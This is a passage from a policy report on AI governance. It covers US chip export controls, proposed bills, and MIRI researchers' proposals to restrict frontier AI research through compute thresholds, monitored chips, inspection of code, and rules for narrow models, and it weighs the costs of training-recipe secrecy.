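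Since 19 November, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed a licence, except those to companies based in the United States, which must report monthly. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's full effect will not show before 2027. Moonshot has predicted that losing all its overseas chips would double the time between its major releases. The formula also gives a doubling if the loss halves Moonshot's budget and H is close to zero.

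The same rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also removes a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the parameters that training produces, so a rival that gets them can use the model without the recipe or the compute needed to train it.

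Congress may tighten chip controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking, which any serious cap on hardware would also need. The Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making equipment. Nvidia has said that it no longer sells the H200 in China. On 1 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had reached China despite the rules.

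### Restricting the research itself

If small experiments can improve training methods and chip limits cannot stop small experiments, a lasting limit on AI development has to cover research too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such a regime. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold useless.

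Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the threshold is 10^24. A developer could train an equally capable model under the threshold after a little over four years at the slower rate, or about 13 months at the faster one. The highest estimates may include gains that depend on large scale or on learning from stronger models, so the slower rate may be the safer guide. At either rate, a fixed threshold eventually stops covering the dangerous model.

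Scher examines how governments could check that others were complying with bans on research, but doesn't decide which research to ban. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s unregistered. Running continuously, those chips could repeat the Chinchilla experiments in about ten months. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of the size many published techniques needed, so of the 28 methods he lists, he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. For known AI companies, he favours automated review of their code.

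He also suggests that inspectors check the code for every large training run on monitored chips and look for methods nobody had used before the ban. A secret laboratory might still discover a better method, but using it on the world's largest clusters would reveal it, and the method would be of little use without large-scale compute.

The skill claim matters a lot for this plan because few people can push the frontier forward. If their judgement is hard to replace, governments can watch a fairly small group, and a secret project would struggle to recruit from it unnoticed. This advantage disappears if AI systems learn to do the research. Scher says a developer would then need only compute, so H would fall towards zero, and anyone who copied such a system would have a trained research team.

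He guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. If budgets fell by the same proportion, a 3-month delay would grow to between 28 months and 24 years. The estimate depends on credible enforcement, which would be hardest against a government running its own secret programme.

Scher, Barnett and Rahman all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their papers are not independent support for restricting research. All three acknowledge serious drawbacks. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or excessive surveillance, and that badly written rules could stop harmless research. Nobody has yet found a workable definition of the research that a treaty would ban, and a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train will often make a general one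 cheaper too.

### What secrecy costs

Companies that keep their training recipes secret also make it harder for outsiders to check their claims. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a website's guesses for some models, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume how much compute went to experiments. Legislators lack the same data when they try to judge whether a threshold or an export rule works.

Barnett warns that without a view into the companies, governments might not know that a dangerous model existed until its developer released it. He recommends mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, outside audits and possibly permanent inspectors, like those at American nuclear power plants. Most of these measures need not reveal training methods to competitors, because inspectors can keep confidential what a published report would disclose. A company can therefore protect its methods and still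 accept scrutiny, provided outsiders have the right to inspect it.

Secrecy also hinders safety research. Outside groups that want to learn why a model behaves as it does, or whether a safety method still works in a large model, need to know how the developer trained it. Their budgets are much smaller than Z.ai's. A university laboratory spending $1 million a year would need a century to rediscover a secret that costs $100 million to find, so secrecy that delays a competitor by days can shut out independent researchers almost completely.

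A company can publish its safety work and keep the rest secret. Amodei said that Anthropic published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because he considers it a public good. Other methods are harder to classify. Amodei offered Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, as an example of responsible development, but it also helps to make a useful product, so publishing it helps competitors too.

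Secrecy gives only partial protection, since it does not prevent distillation or stop employees from leaving. Stricter internal secrecy, with each team knowing only part of the recipe, would reduce what one person can take away. But it would also make it harder for teams to combine their work, which is one of the organisational skills a strong developer needs.

Where legal, longer notice periods or noncompete agreements would slow the loss of staff, but they would also keep researchers from moving to universities or safety groups. Pay and access to chips may be better ways to keep people. A company with plenty of compute has an advantage in keeping staff, so chip limits on its rivals indirectly protect its know-how.

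Secrecy is most justified for a specific result that would help a dangerous project and that few outsiders need, and least justified for facts about how much compute a model took or how it performed in safety tests. Those facts help regulators a great deal and competitors little.

### Open recipes and rules for narrow tools

Some proposals would stop the training of more capable general AI systems and let development continue only for narrow purposes, such as predicting protein shapes. Under Barnett's regime, governments could still permit small training runs and runs in narrow, safe areas if monitors could verify what the chips were doing. People could also keep using existing models that were not dangerous.

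Open recipes limit what a rule for narrow tools can achieve. Hugging Face's playbook, the Tülu methods and DeepSeek's papers describe how to train general language models, and nobody can withdraw them. For the level of ability they cover, s is already close to zero, so secrecy can hold back almost nothing. Barnett rates progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse and the loss of control over chips as difficult to reverse. The rule would therefore have to work mainly through chips, and it could hold back only models that need more compute than unmonitored groups can collect.

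The rule would also have to define a narrow model. The same chips and much of the same software can train a narrow model or a general one, and the difference is mostly in the data and the tasks. Scher's example is an agreement that would limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set mark on tests of AI research skill. Inspectors would need to see the data to enforce the first condition. The second is less reliable because tests cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

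Post-training is another difficulty, because a developer can start from an open general model and train it further with far less compute than the original run used. The draft treaty would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $225,000 at the prices used earlier. That might stop a large reinforcement learning programme, but smaller adjustments would remain legal, and the open model would still be available. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett says nobody can prove that all copies of a model are gone.

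Running a model is also much harder to control than training one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but Barnett notes that a cluster of just a few can run it. If a released model was general enough to be dangerous, a rule for narrow tools would have to cover those small clusters too. He therefore argues for acting before anyone trains such a model.

Published recipes would help enforcement in one way, by giving inspectors the list of known methods they need to compare training code against. A company using a standard recipe for a medical or scientific model could then show that it had added nothing new. If every recipe were secret, inspectors would have to learn each company's methods before they could recognise a forbidden one. Published recipes would also let small laboratories build narrow tools without paying to repeat the original experiments.
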